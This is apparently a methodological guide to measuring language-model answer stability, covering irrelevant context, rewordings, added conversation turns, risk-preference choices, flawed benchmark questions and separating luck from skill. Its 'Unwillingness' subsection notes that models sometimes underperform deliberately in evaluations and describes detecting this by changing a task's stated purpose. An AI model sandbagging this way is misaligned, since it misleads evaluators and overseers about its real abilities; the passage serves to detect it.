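In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on questions from four benchmarks: 500 each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). They wrote ten irrelevant contexts of about 10,000 tokens each, made of random strings of three to eight letters such as "grfogdm", and sent each one as a separate message before the question. The models answered each question 20 times without context and twice with each of the ten contexts, so that both conditions had 20 runs per question. The models used no extended reasoning, or as little as their settings allowed.

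Instability, as before, is the average of |Δ*ᵢ*|, where Δ*ᵢ* is question *i*'s success rate with context minus its success rate without it. A second measure covers only the largest drops:

**Worst-tail Degradation = −(average of Δ*ᵢ* over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δ*ᵢ*)**

Suppose the changes for ten questions are −0.60, −0.10, +0.20, +0.40 and six zeros. The average change is −0.01, instability is 0.13 and Worst-tail Degradation is 0.60.

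The table gives some of the results in per cent or percentage points, with instability and the worst-tenth drop corrected for chance.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without context | Average change | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
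| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Most of the losses come from a few questions. Before the correction for chance, GPT-5.4's instability on MMLU-Pro was 6.7 points, made up of 4.4 points of losses and 2.3 points of gains, for an average change of −2.1 points. Scores on the 50 worst questions fell by an average of 36.8 points, which accounts for about 84% of the losses.

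Instability alone does not show whether context helps or harms. Mistral and Gemini have similar instability on GPQA, but Gemini mostly improved, while Mistral's success rate on its worst tenth of questions fell by more than half. Low instability can also be a floor effect. GPT-4.1 gets so few questions right on Humanity's Last Exam that its score has little room to fall.

Both measures can miss instability because they average over the ten contexts. If one string of pseudo-words raises a question's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.1, the average change is zero. Two runs per context are too few to detect these opposite effects on a single question. An evaluator who wants to know whether the *particular* irrelevant text matters would need fewer contexts and more runs of each.

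#### What the changed answers look like

Zhang and colleagues had another model classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions where its success rate changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up 62% of the errors that appeared with context, but only 37% of the errors that disappeared with context. Of the errors that disappeared, 21% came from answering a different question from the one asked.

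One question is which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. Without context, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which is not a vowel, and with context it correctly chose E. Another question is 22 / 2 + 9. In the examples shown, GPT-5.4 began its reply with "19" in both conditions. Without context, it then worked out the sum and corrected its answer to 20. With context, it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and kept its first answer. The right answer depended on the model correcting an error partway through its reply, so a small disturbance could plausibly change the result.

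### Correcting instability for chance

Absolute changes can't be negative, so chance adds to measured instability instead of cancelling out. With 20 runs per condition, a question with a success probability of 0.5 in both conditions shows an average absolute change of about 13 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise with a bootstrap that uses only the runs without context. For each question, they drew 20 results at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, as a fake baseline, then drew ten groups of two from the same 20 as fake contexts. Any difference between the fake baseline and the fake contexts is due to chance. They calculated both measures from the fake data, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and subtracted each measure's average from its observed value. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the noise floor was 2.1 points for instability, which reduced it from 6.7 to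 4.6, and 10.6 points for the worst tenth, which reduced it from 36.8 to 26.2.

The worst tenth has a much higher noise floor because its questions are chosen for their low scores, and some scored low through bad luck. This is regression toward the mean again, and the remedy is again to pick the questions with one set of runs and measure them with another. Zhang and colleagues split each question's runs under each condition into two random halves, picked the worst tenth using one half and measured its drop in the other. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

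This gives GPT-5.4 a worst-tenth drop of 29.0 points on MMLU-Pro, with a 95% interval from 19.9 to 38.1. The split-sample figure is higher than the subtracted one in 31 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, which suggests that subtraction removes too much. When a question has a large real drop, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured drop as to enlarge it, so there is little excess to subtract. The split-sample figure may also understate the drop for the true worst tenth, because ten runs per condition are too few to always identify the right questions.

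#### Does uncertainty predict which questions change?

Added context might affect a model more on questions it already answers inconsistently. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate without context, and compared it with the squared change over all 1,690 questions. The rank correlation was 0.66.

Most of that correlation was an artefact. Uncertain questions vary more between reruns, so they show larger squared changes even if context has no effect. Both quantities were also calculated from the same runs without context. When Zhang and colleagues used separate runs for each, the correlation fell to 0.21.

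The lower figure still reflects a real relationship. Because the estimates come from few runs, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.43. In simulations that shifted every question's log-odds of success by the same amount, the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.04, so the result is not just due to success rates changing more easily on uncertain questions.

Neither uncertainty nor question ambiguity, which three language models judged, predicted whether context would help or hurt. An evaluator can therefore use uncertainty to decide which questions to rerun most often, but not to predict which correct answers will become wrong.

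### What makes context instability larger or smaller

#### Type and length of context

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, unrelated web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three produced instability, and the conversation produced the most. The conversation result matters because evaluators sometimes put many questions into one conversation to save money.

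The context types partly affect the same questions. The average correlation between their per-question changes was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. Measurement noise lowers both numbers. Assuming all context types were measured as reliably as the pseudo-words, the correlations without noise would be about 0.44 and 0.39.

Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to change some answers. Longer contexts generally had a larger effect, but GPT-5.5's worst-tenth drop stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000 tokens.

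It is risky to treat a longer irrelevant context as a more severe version of a shorter one. For GPT-5.4, the per-question changes with 10 and 100 tokens had a correlation of 0.59, but the correlation between 10 and 10,000 tokens was only 0.08. A long context therefore mostly affects different questions from a short one. If a model stops answering a question correctly at 10 tokens and answers it correctly again at 10,000, it has not necessarily overcome the original disturbance, since the longer text may disturb something else.

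#### Reasoning effort

Models are more stable when they reason before answering. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tenth drop fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Accuracy without context rose only from 78.0% to 81.2%, so having fewer wrong answers does not by itself explain the added stability. On SimpleQA, the worst-tenth drop fell less, from 11.8 to 7.6 points, perhaps because thinking longer does little to help a model recall a forgotten fact.

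For GPT-5.4, most of the benefit came from going from no reasoning to low effort. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tenth drop further. At high effort, calculation mistakes had largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes answered the wrong question or applied the wrong rule.

#### Training stage

To see when instability arises during training, Zhang and colleagues tested saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from different stages. They used MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with contexts of 1,000 tokens. To avoid sampling noise, they measured the probability the model gave to the right option instead of sampling answers.

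Instability grew during pretraining as the model became more accurate. It rose sharply early in the next stage, midtraining, and then settled at a lower level. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, raised instability substantially but changed accuracy only a little. Training on preferences between pairs of answers raised instability again.

Other models show a similar difference between their base and finished versions. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5% with this later training, but its worst-tenth drop grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. For Qwen3.5 9B, the drop grew from 13.7 to 21.3 points.

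The later training can push answer probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so that the same disturbance produces a larger change whenever it reverses which of two options is more likely. The training may therefore not have made these models easier to confuse. Comparing the changes in log-odds would help separate the two explanations.

### Rewordings

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on rewordings of questions from two factual benchmarks (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions) and two maths benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, with instructions such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone. The researchers discarded rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, and kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini judged the meaning to be identical and a second model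 found that each version implied the other. All models ran with random word choice turned off.

Average accuracy across the wordings differed from accuracy on the original wording by at most 7.3 points. Because averages can hide changes on individual questions, Faghih and colleagues calculated a mismatch rate, the share of questions where the result on the original wording differs from the most common result across all wordings.

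Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 23.12% on TruthfulQA, although its accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote. The mismatch rate includes changes between a wrong answer and no answer, because the factual benchmarks graded results as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The published rates correspond to 89 mismatches among 385 questions. The model lost 22 right answers, gained 22, and moved between a wrong answer and no answer on the other 45. The gross change, as defined by the four-cell table, is therefore 11.4%.

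#### Right in all wordings or in at least one

The table gives results on TruthfulQA in per cent.

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Right in all | Right in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.7 | 38.6 | 16.9 | 63.0 |

Faghih and colleagues call the last column "latent capability". They argue that a model is very unlikely to answer an open-ended question correctly by luck, so one success is strong evidence that it has the knowledge but sometimes fails to retrieve it.

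The argument is convincing for an obscure name or date, but weaker for questions with only a few plausible answers, which are common on TruthfulQA. It also does not show that the change in wording led to the correct answer. If a model has a success probability of 0.1 on every wording, it will be right at least once in nine attempts 61% of the time. Turning off random word choice does not rule out chance, because any small change to the text can change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely. A fair comparison would ask the question in its original wording the same number of times, with random word choice turned on. Only a higher number of successes with the rewordings would suggest that rewording helped.

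"Right in all" has the opposite weakness, since a single faulty rewording can keep a question out of this group. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic filter on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA but only 92.4% of those from GSM8K. GSM8K questions averaged 8.4 rewordings each, so if 7.6% of the rewordings changed the meaning and the errors were spread at random, about half the questions would have at least one faulty rewording.

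When Faghih and colleagues applied a stricter filter, requiring GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K rewording, agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose slightly for the small Qwen3 0.6B, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faulty rewordings may therefore explain a third to a half of the apparent instability of strong models on easy maths, but little of the instability of weak ones. The paper also gives two conflicting "right in all" figures for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%, so the TruthfulQA results are a safer guide.

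#### Size, reasoning and self-rewording

Larger Qwen3 models were generally more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning helped further. With reasoning, the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly in every wording rose from 44.1% to 69.8%. But the first figure covers 388 questions and the second only 275, so part of the difference may come from which questions remained.

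Faghih and colleagues also had seven models reword each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six got more questions right, which the researchers take as evidence that rewording helps a model retrieve what it knows. The detailed results support this only weakly. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 18.9% to 15.3%. GPT-4.1's results fit the researchers' interpretation better, since its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 44.1% to 45.4%.

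### Added conversation turns

In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on benchmark questions embedded in short conversations. Some conversations suggest the user's first language, education or insurance status. Others contain "baits", such as a false hint, a loosely related fact, or the follow-up "Are you sure?"

Their degradation rate is the loss rate, and their flip rate is the gross change. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the loosely related fact had the largest effect of any bait, with a degradation rate of 27.2%.

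These results should not be pooled with those for pseudo-words, because following a false hint to a particular wrong answer is a different failure from being disturbed by meaningless text. The samples are also small, with 15 problems from a maths competition and 100 questions from HealthBench. The models ran with random word choice, and Kondrup and colleagues give no degradation rate for asking the unaltered question again, so the share of losses due to chance is unknown.

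### Choices with no right answer

Some evaluations measure a model's preferences, so their questions have no right or wrong answers. The evaluator can still measure disagreement, entropy and the spread of results, but has to decide which changes to the input should leave the choice unchanged.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, studied how models choose between a gamble and a sure payment. The gamble has a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and otherwise pays nothing, so it is worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers offered 11 sure payments, ranging from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times each. They then estimated the model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment at which it is indifferent between the two options. A value well below 10 means the model avoids risk.

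They measured two kinds of stability. *Sampling stability* is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. *Perturbation stability* is the largest difference in the certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt. For the two largest sets of versions, they used only the 80% of results that varied least, to keep a few outliers from determining the result.

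The table gives both in tokens. Despite the word "stability", higher numbers mean less stable choices.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| 37 rewordings | 0.860 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 31 added sentences | 0.907 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Order of the two options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
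| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 |

The paper's text calls Opus 5 more stable than the other models, but these numbers show that it is the least stable.

Sampling stability, measured by repeating the same prompt, gives a noise floor for the effects of changing it. Suppose each of Opus 5's certainty equivalents has a chance error of 0.312 tokens. Two versions of the prompt would then differ by about 0.35 tokens on average even if the change had no effect. The observed differences for option order (0.950) and for showing the amounts together or separately (1.459) are much larger. With 37 rewordings, however, chance alone would spread the middle 80% of results over about 0.76 tokens, not far below the observed 0.860. Opus 5 may therefore be sensitive to order and layout but hardly to wording. If 0.312 instead describes single runs and each certainty equivalent combines many runs,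 the noise floor is lower and the effect of wording is real.

#### Why a stable choice need not be a stable preference

The other three models may have near-zero values because they calculate their answers. A model that computes 0.5 × 20 = 10 and picks the larger number will make the same choice whatever the wording. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this explanation because successive OpenAI models became more stable as they moved closer to the expected value. Early models were also closer to the expected value when they could explain their reasoning or see all the amounts together, which makes the calculation easier.

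Models can also be stable when they follow a rule other than expected value. In some of the study's realistic scenarios, a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models avoided risk in these scenarios, and rewording changed their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. In scenarios where a low result had no such consequence, risk-averse choices shifted by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively suggest that models are stable when the prompt points to a single rule, whatever that rule is.

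Stability under rewording is also weak evidence of stability under larger changes. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable in the 20-token game. With dollar amounts, it was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble.

Refusals need their own category, as missing answers do in other evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, its refusal rate was 89% when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. Analysing only the choices the model made would hide this order effect.

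## Interpreting questions the model always gets wrong

When a model gets a question wrong under every condition, evaluators usually suspect a "fundamental limitation", meaning something the model cannot do however they present it. There are six other possible explanations, which the table lists in the order to check them. The reference answer comes first because an error in it would also make the scoring of every later check unreliable.

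| Explanation | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | Experts answer the question before they see the reference | They agree on another answer, or disagree with each other |
| Input read incorrectly | The model copies out the content it needs | The copy contains an error, and correcting it leads to the right answer |
| Unhelpful input form | The model gets the same content in another form | It succeeds more often than in reruns of the old form |
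| Too little reasoning or too few attempts | The evaluator asks for written working, raises limits and adds runs | Right answers appear |
| Fact held but not recalled | The model picks the fact out from plausible alternatives | It does much better than guessing |
| Unwillingness | The model gets the same work with a different stated purpose | Success depends on the purpose |

Whenever evaluators test whether new help lets the model answer a question, they should also rerun the original question, because some failures disappear on a rerun without help.

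### Wrong or ambiguous reference answers

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 3,662 questions from fifteen older benchmarks for flaws. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They removed 662 questions as contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, including 352 from a single set of questions about photographs. In the other fourteen sets, they also corrected 26 reference answers. One removed maths problem describes ten cattle stalls and then divides cows among "the twenty stalls". On most of the benchmarks, flawed questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures.

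The better a model is, the more likely it is that a question it always gets wrong is flawed. In the sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 27 of 300 questions were flawed. If a model fails half of the flawed questions and 30% of the 273 sound ones, flawed questions make up about 14% of its failures. If it still fails half of the flawed questions but only 3% of the sound ones, that share rises to about 62%.

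On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model scored 100%. For example, most models from early 2025 failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They answered that "it" was the pen instead of the coffee.

Coding benchmarks can be flawed even after careful review. Three engineers checked each of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a particular implementation, which affected 35.5% of the tasks. For example, one test imports a function named "get_annotation", but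 that name does not appear in the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Two features of that audit are worth copying. Reviewers formed their own judgement before they read the automated analysis, and the AI agents that investigated each task could read the surrounding code, which matters because a vague description is still fair if nearby code makes its meaning clear.

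Another model's success on a question doesn't prove that the question is sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the task description left out. The detail came from the software's release notes, and OpenAI takes its appearance as a sign that the model had seen the material in training.

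#### Finding flawed questions from many models' answers

An evaluator with too many failures to review by hand can use the results of other models to decide where to start. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that one underlying ability determines how well a model does on a benchmark. The standard formula is:

**probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

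Under this formula, better models do better on every question, so scores on any two questions should rise and fall together across models. A wrong reference answer reverses this pattern. Suppose the reference answer is C but the correct answer is B. A strong model that chooses B 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three options gets credit about 3% of the time, while a weak model that guesses at random gets credit 25% of the time.

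Truong and colleagues flag questions whose results correlate poorly or negatively with the total score or with the other questions. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The method can also flag a question because it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) uses a more flexible measure. For each pair of questions, it calculates how much of the variation in results on one question can be explained by a never-decreasing function of the results on the other, then averages over all pairs. On GSM8K, this measure ranked a random flawed question as more suspicious than a random sound one 87.3% of the time. The ordinary correlation between questions, which a spreadsheet can calculate, was nearly as good at 87.2%. Neither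 measure identifies the type of flaw.

These methods can't show whether a question that every model gets wrong is flawed or just very hard. A correlation is undefined when all the results are the same, and Hardy and colleagues' formula gives every such question a score of zero. The water-chemistry benchmark PHREEQC-MCQ-200 contains one such question. All ten methods that Zhang and colleagues tried failed on it because the simulator rounds its output, and the rounded number fits two of the answer options. Finding the cause required an expert's review.

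### Failure to read the input

The next step is to check whether the model read the content correctly. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as text and as pictures of the text. In one test, the model transcribed the picture, then answered from its transcription in a separate call. InternVL3-8B scored 42.5% on GSM8K from pictures and 87.9% from its transcriptions, so it could evidently read most of the problems it had failed as pictures.

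If the model still fails after transcribing, the result is harder to interpret, because transcribing can itself cause errors. GPT-5.2, for example, fell from 96.5% to 68.2% on the same problems. The evaluator therefore has to compare the transcription with the original text.

Overall transcription accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the task. Across models and tasks, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between the share of words transcribed wrongly and task accuracy. An answer may be unaffected by ten misspelt names but wrong because of one misread minus sign. It is better to check only the numbers, names and symbols that the answer depends on, correct any errors and ask again. For a photograph, the evaluator can ask about each necessary detail separately, such as how many people are visible or what colour a sign is.

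### Unhelpful input form

A model may read its input correctly and still have trouble because of how the content is arranged. Besides the outline described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested direct simulator output on PHREEQC-MCQ-200, cut to either 100,000 or 500,000 characters.

| Questions failed, out of 200 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the outline and with 100,000 characters | 33 | 51 | 50 |
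| With all three forms | 27 | 30 | 38 |
| Share of the first row recovered by the third form | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The form of the output may have caused fewer than 21 of GPT-5.2's 51 failures, because the third form also gave each model another attempt, and the models would have answered some questions correctly on any new attempt.

The four outline runs described earlier provide an estimate of how many questions GPT-5.1 would recover by chance. On average, the model failed about 68 questions in both of any two runs and 51 in all of any three. A third run with nothing changed would therefore have recovered about 25% of the questions that had failed twice, and the third form recovered 24%. The comparison is rough because the model's success rate differed between forms, but it gives no reason to think the third form helped GPT-5.1 with these questions. Zhang and colleagues give no per-question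 rerun counts for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, so the share of those models' recoveries that is due to chance is unknown.

Nor are the remaining failures necessarily a hard core, since each of the three forms had only one run.

Finding the first wrong step in an attempt shows which kind of help is worth testing. An expert reviewed all 55 errors that GPT-5.4 made with the outline. In 33, the model had confidently set up the wrong simulation, so the right number was not in the output and displaying the output differently would not have helped. In 12, the right answer was in the output but the model did not use it, so a clearer display might fix these errors.

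### Too little reasoning or too few attempts

Some failures disappear when the model works through the problem at greater length. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per GSM8K problem when given text, but only 32 when given a picture. One problem asks how fast a hiker must walk the last six miles of a trail to reach a certain average speed. The model worked out the remaining time and correctly answered 6 when given text, but wrote only "12" when given a picture.

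Sun and colleagues then added the sentence "Please think step-by-step." to the picture. The table shows GSM8K accuracy (%) for the four models that gained most.

| Model | Text | Picture | Picture with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 73.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 40.4 |

These are averages, but they show the minimum number of individual questions that went from wrong to right. Qwen3-VL-8B failed 914 of the 1,319 problems at first and 172 after the change, so it must have solved at least 742 of the problems it had failed. Chance cannot explain a change of that size, although small differences in rendering and model settings between the two tests may have contributed. Pixtral failed 96% of the problems as text but solved most of them from pictures once it was instructed to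 reason, so plain text can't be relied on as the fair test of ability.

Training also restored the missing reasoning. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on its own correct text solutions, paired with pictures of the problems, and its accuracy on pictures rose to 92.7%. They left the part of the model that processes images unchanged, so it must already have been passing on enough information. But because training changes the model, this result is evidence of what a lightly trained version can do, and it is weaker evidence about the original model than a success from a prompt.

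Sun and colleagues conclude that short reasoning is the main cause of the gap between text and pictures, though they acknowledge that their evidence is not fully causal. InternVL3-8B does not fit this explanation well, because it wrote slightly more for pictures (142 words) than for text (131 words) yet scored 35 points lower on pictures. Part of the extra length may have been transcription, so word count is only a rough measure of reasoning.

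In other tasks, the model needs a tool. On PHREEQC-MCQ-200 without the simulator, asking for step-by-step reasoning changed the accuracy of the six models in the main comparison by between −4 and +8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 140 times as much when asked to reason this way, and its accuracy rose from 37.0% to 43.0%. With the simulator, it scored 84.0%. A claim about what a model cannot do should therefore state which tools it had.

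The step limit matters for only some models. About two thirds of the failures by Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended at the 24-step limit, so a higher limit is worth testing. None of GPT-5.1's 92 failures in the original run ended at that limit. Too few attempts can also make a hard question look impossible, so each condition needs at least the 20 runs recommended earlier.

### Facts the model lacks and facts it fails to recall

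When a model gets a factual question wrong, it may never have learned the fact, or it may hold the fact and fail to produce it. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi et al., 2024) draws this distinction. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) looked for unexpressed knowledge in three open models by training a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activity. By this measure, the models held about 40% more factual knowledge than their outputs showed. For some questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeated failure on a question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

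Most evaluators can't inspect a commercial model's internal activity, but they can test whether the model recognizes the right answer. The evaluator writes ten multiple-choice versions of the question, each with three new and plausible wrong options, and varies the position of the right one. A model that guesses at random gets at least nine right only about 3 times in 100,000. If a model that always fails the open question gets nine or ten right, it very probably has some relevant knowledge. It may still be choosing the option that sounds most likely, so it helps to run the same test on facts the model can't have learned, such as events after its training ended.

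If the model fails the recognition test too, the evaluator can state the fact in the prompt. A right answer then suggests that the model lacked only the fact. If the answer is still wrong, the model also has trouble using the fact, and more knowledge alone would not be enough to answer the question.

### Unwillingness

A model can also fail a question because it does not use an ability it has. Open refusals are easy to spot, and an evaluator who records missing answers separately will already have excluded them from this class. Poor work without a refusal is much harder to detect, and models sometimes underperform deliberately in evaluations.

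Changing only the stated purpose of a task can help show whether a model that always fails it is unable or unwilling to do it. Suppose a model fails to repair a program in 20 out of 20 runs when the prompt describes the program as part of a surveillance system, but succeeds in 12 out of 20 when the prompt calls it a stock-control system. The 12 successes show that the model is able to repair the program. If it fails under both descriptions, unwillingness is less likely but still possible, because something in the work itself may be causing it.

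### The same wrong answer or different ones

An evaluator can choose which check to run first by looking at whether the wrong answers agree. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random among the three wrong ones has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row. Ten identical wrong answers point to a stable cause, such as a wrong reference answer, a repeated misreading or a false belief. Scattered wrong answers point to guessing, missing information or slips in a long calculation.

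Comparing several models also helps distinguish faulty questions from model weaknesses. Vendrow and colleagues expect strong models to reject an incorrect reference answer, and to disagree with each other when a question is badly written. But agreement on an answer marked wrong does not prove that the reference is bad, because models can share a weakness. When the cleaned questions asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

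A model can also repeat a wrong answer because it has a preference for a particular letter. Without the simulator, GPT-5.4 chose B on 109 of the 200 PHREEQC questions, although B was correct on only 47. When the correct answer was A, it was right 7.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A preference like this can produce the same wrong answer in every run without any false belief about chemistry. Shuffling the options separates the two causes, because a model with a letter preference keeps choosing the same letter even when it labels a different answer.

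Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 has a blind spot for questions whose answer is C, because it failed 14 of those 48 questions (29%) in all four outline runs, compared with 17% of questions with other answers. The evidence is weak, since a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time and C was the most extreme of the four letters.

### Wording the conclusion

Failing one question, however many times, can't establish a fundamental limitation, because some form of help that nobody has tried may still work. Groups of new questions provide stronger evidence. To test for a weakness in ordering events, for example, the evaluator could write 50 short passages and ask two questions about each, one for the first event and one for the second. If a model almost always gets the first event right and the second wrong, it can read the passages and identify events, so the weakness is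 specific to asking for the second event, at least with the prompts and tools tested.

The claims you can make about a single question depend on which checks you have run. Each row of the table assumes the evidence in the rows above it.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One wrong answer under each condition | "Not solved in these runs" |
| At least 20 wrong answers and no right ones under each condition | "Solved at most 14% of the time under each tested condition" |
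| Experts confirm the reference answer, and that every version is answerable | "A valid question that this model rarely or never solves under these conditions" |
| The model copies the necessary content correctly and still fails, including in other input forms | "Not solved even when the model has read the input correctly" |
| The model also fails at least 20 times each with longer reasoning, suitable tools, the necessary facts and a different stated purpose | "Not solved by this model under any tested help", followed by a list of the help |

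## Interpreting answers that are right on the original input

A right answer on the original input can have four explanations. The model may have a dependable skill, or a fragile one that fails when the input changes slightly. It may have made a lucky guess. Or it may have answered without using the part of the input that the question is meant to test, such as the image. The table gives invented success probabilities for each explanation on a question with four options.

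| Case | Clean input | Harmless change | Input removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable skill | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Fragile skill | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Lucky guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Answer without the input | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All four can produce a right answer on the first run, and no single column separates them.

### How many right answers are luck

Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or guesses at random. If it knows 60% of the answers, it guesses on the other 40% and gets a quarter of those right, which adds 10 points and brings its accuracy to 70%. One in seven of its right answers is therefore a lucky guess.

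The evaluator now makes a harmless change to every question, and the model makes a new guess wherever it guessed before. It loses three quarters of its correct guesses, which is 7.5 points, and gains a quarter of the 30 points it had guessed wrongly, also 7.5. The gross change is 15 points, although the model can answer the same questions without guessing as before.

For accuracy *a* and *m* options, the model gives:

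**lucky answers = (1 − *a*)/(*m* − 1)**

**expected losses = expected gains = (1 − *a*)/*m***

At 70% accuracy, gross change from fresh guessing is 30 points on yes-or-no questions but only 6 points with ten options.

If the change also destroys some skill, losses exceed gains. Suppose blur turns 8 of the 60 known points into guesses, and 6 of those guesses are wrong. Losses then total 13.5 points while gains stay at 7.5, so accuracy falls from 70% to 64%. More than half of the lost answers were lucky guesses, so any one lost answer probably doesn't reflect a fragile skill. The 6-point fall also understates the loss of skill, because the model guessed right on 2 of the 8 points it no longer knew.

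The formula can help check published results that include no reruns. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, models were wrong on about 12% of the clean MMBench questions. With four options, fresh guessing would change 3% of all answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Under mild damage, 1.8% changed from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. Luck could therefore account for most of the losses that the researchers call genuine failures. Luck doesn't explain the 0.75-point gap between losses and gains, which would correspond to lost skill on about 1% of questions.

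Real models rarely fit the two groups neatly. If a model had a success probability of 0.7 on every question, gross change between two runs would be 42 points instead of 15. If it repeated all its guesses on the second run, gross change would be zero. When the model can be rerun, the measured noise floor is a better guide than the formula.

### Telling luck from fragility

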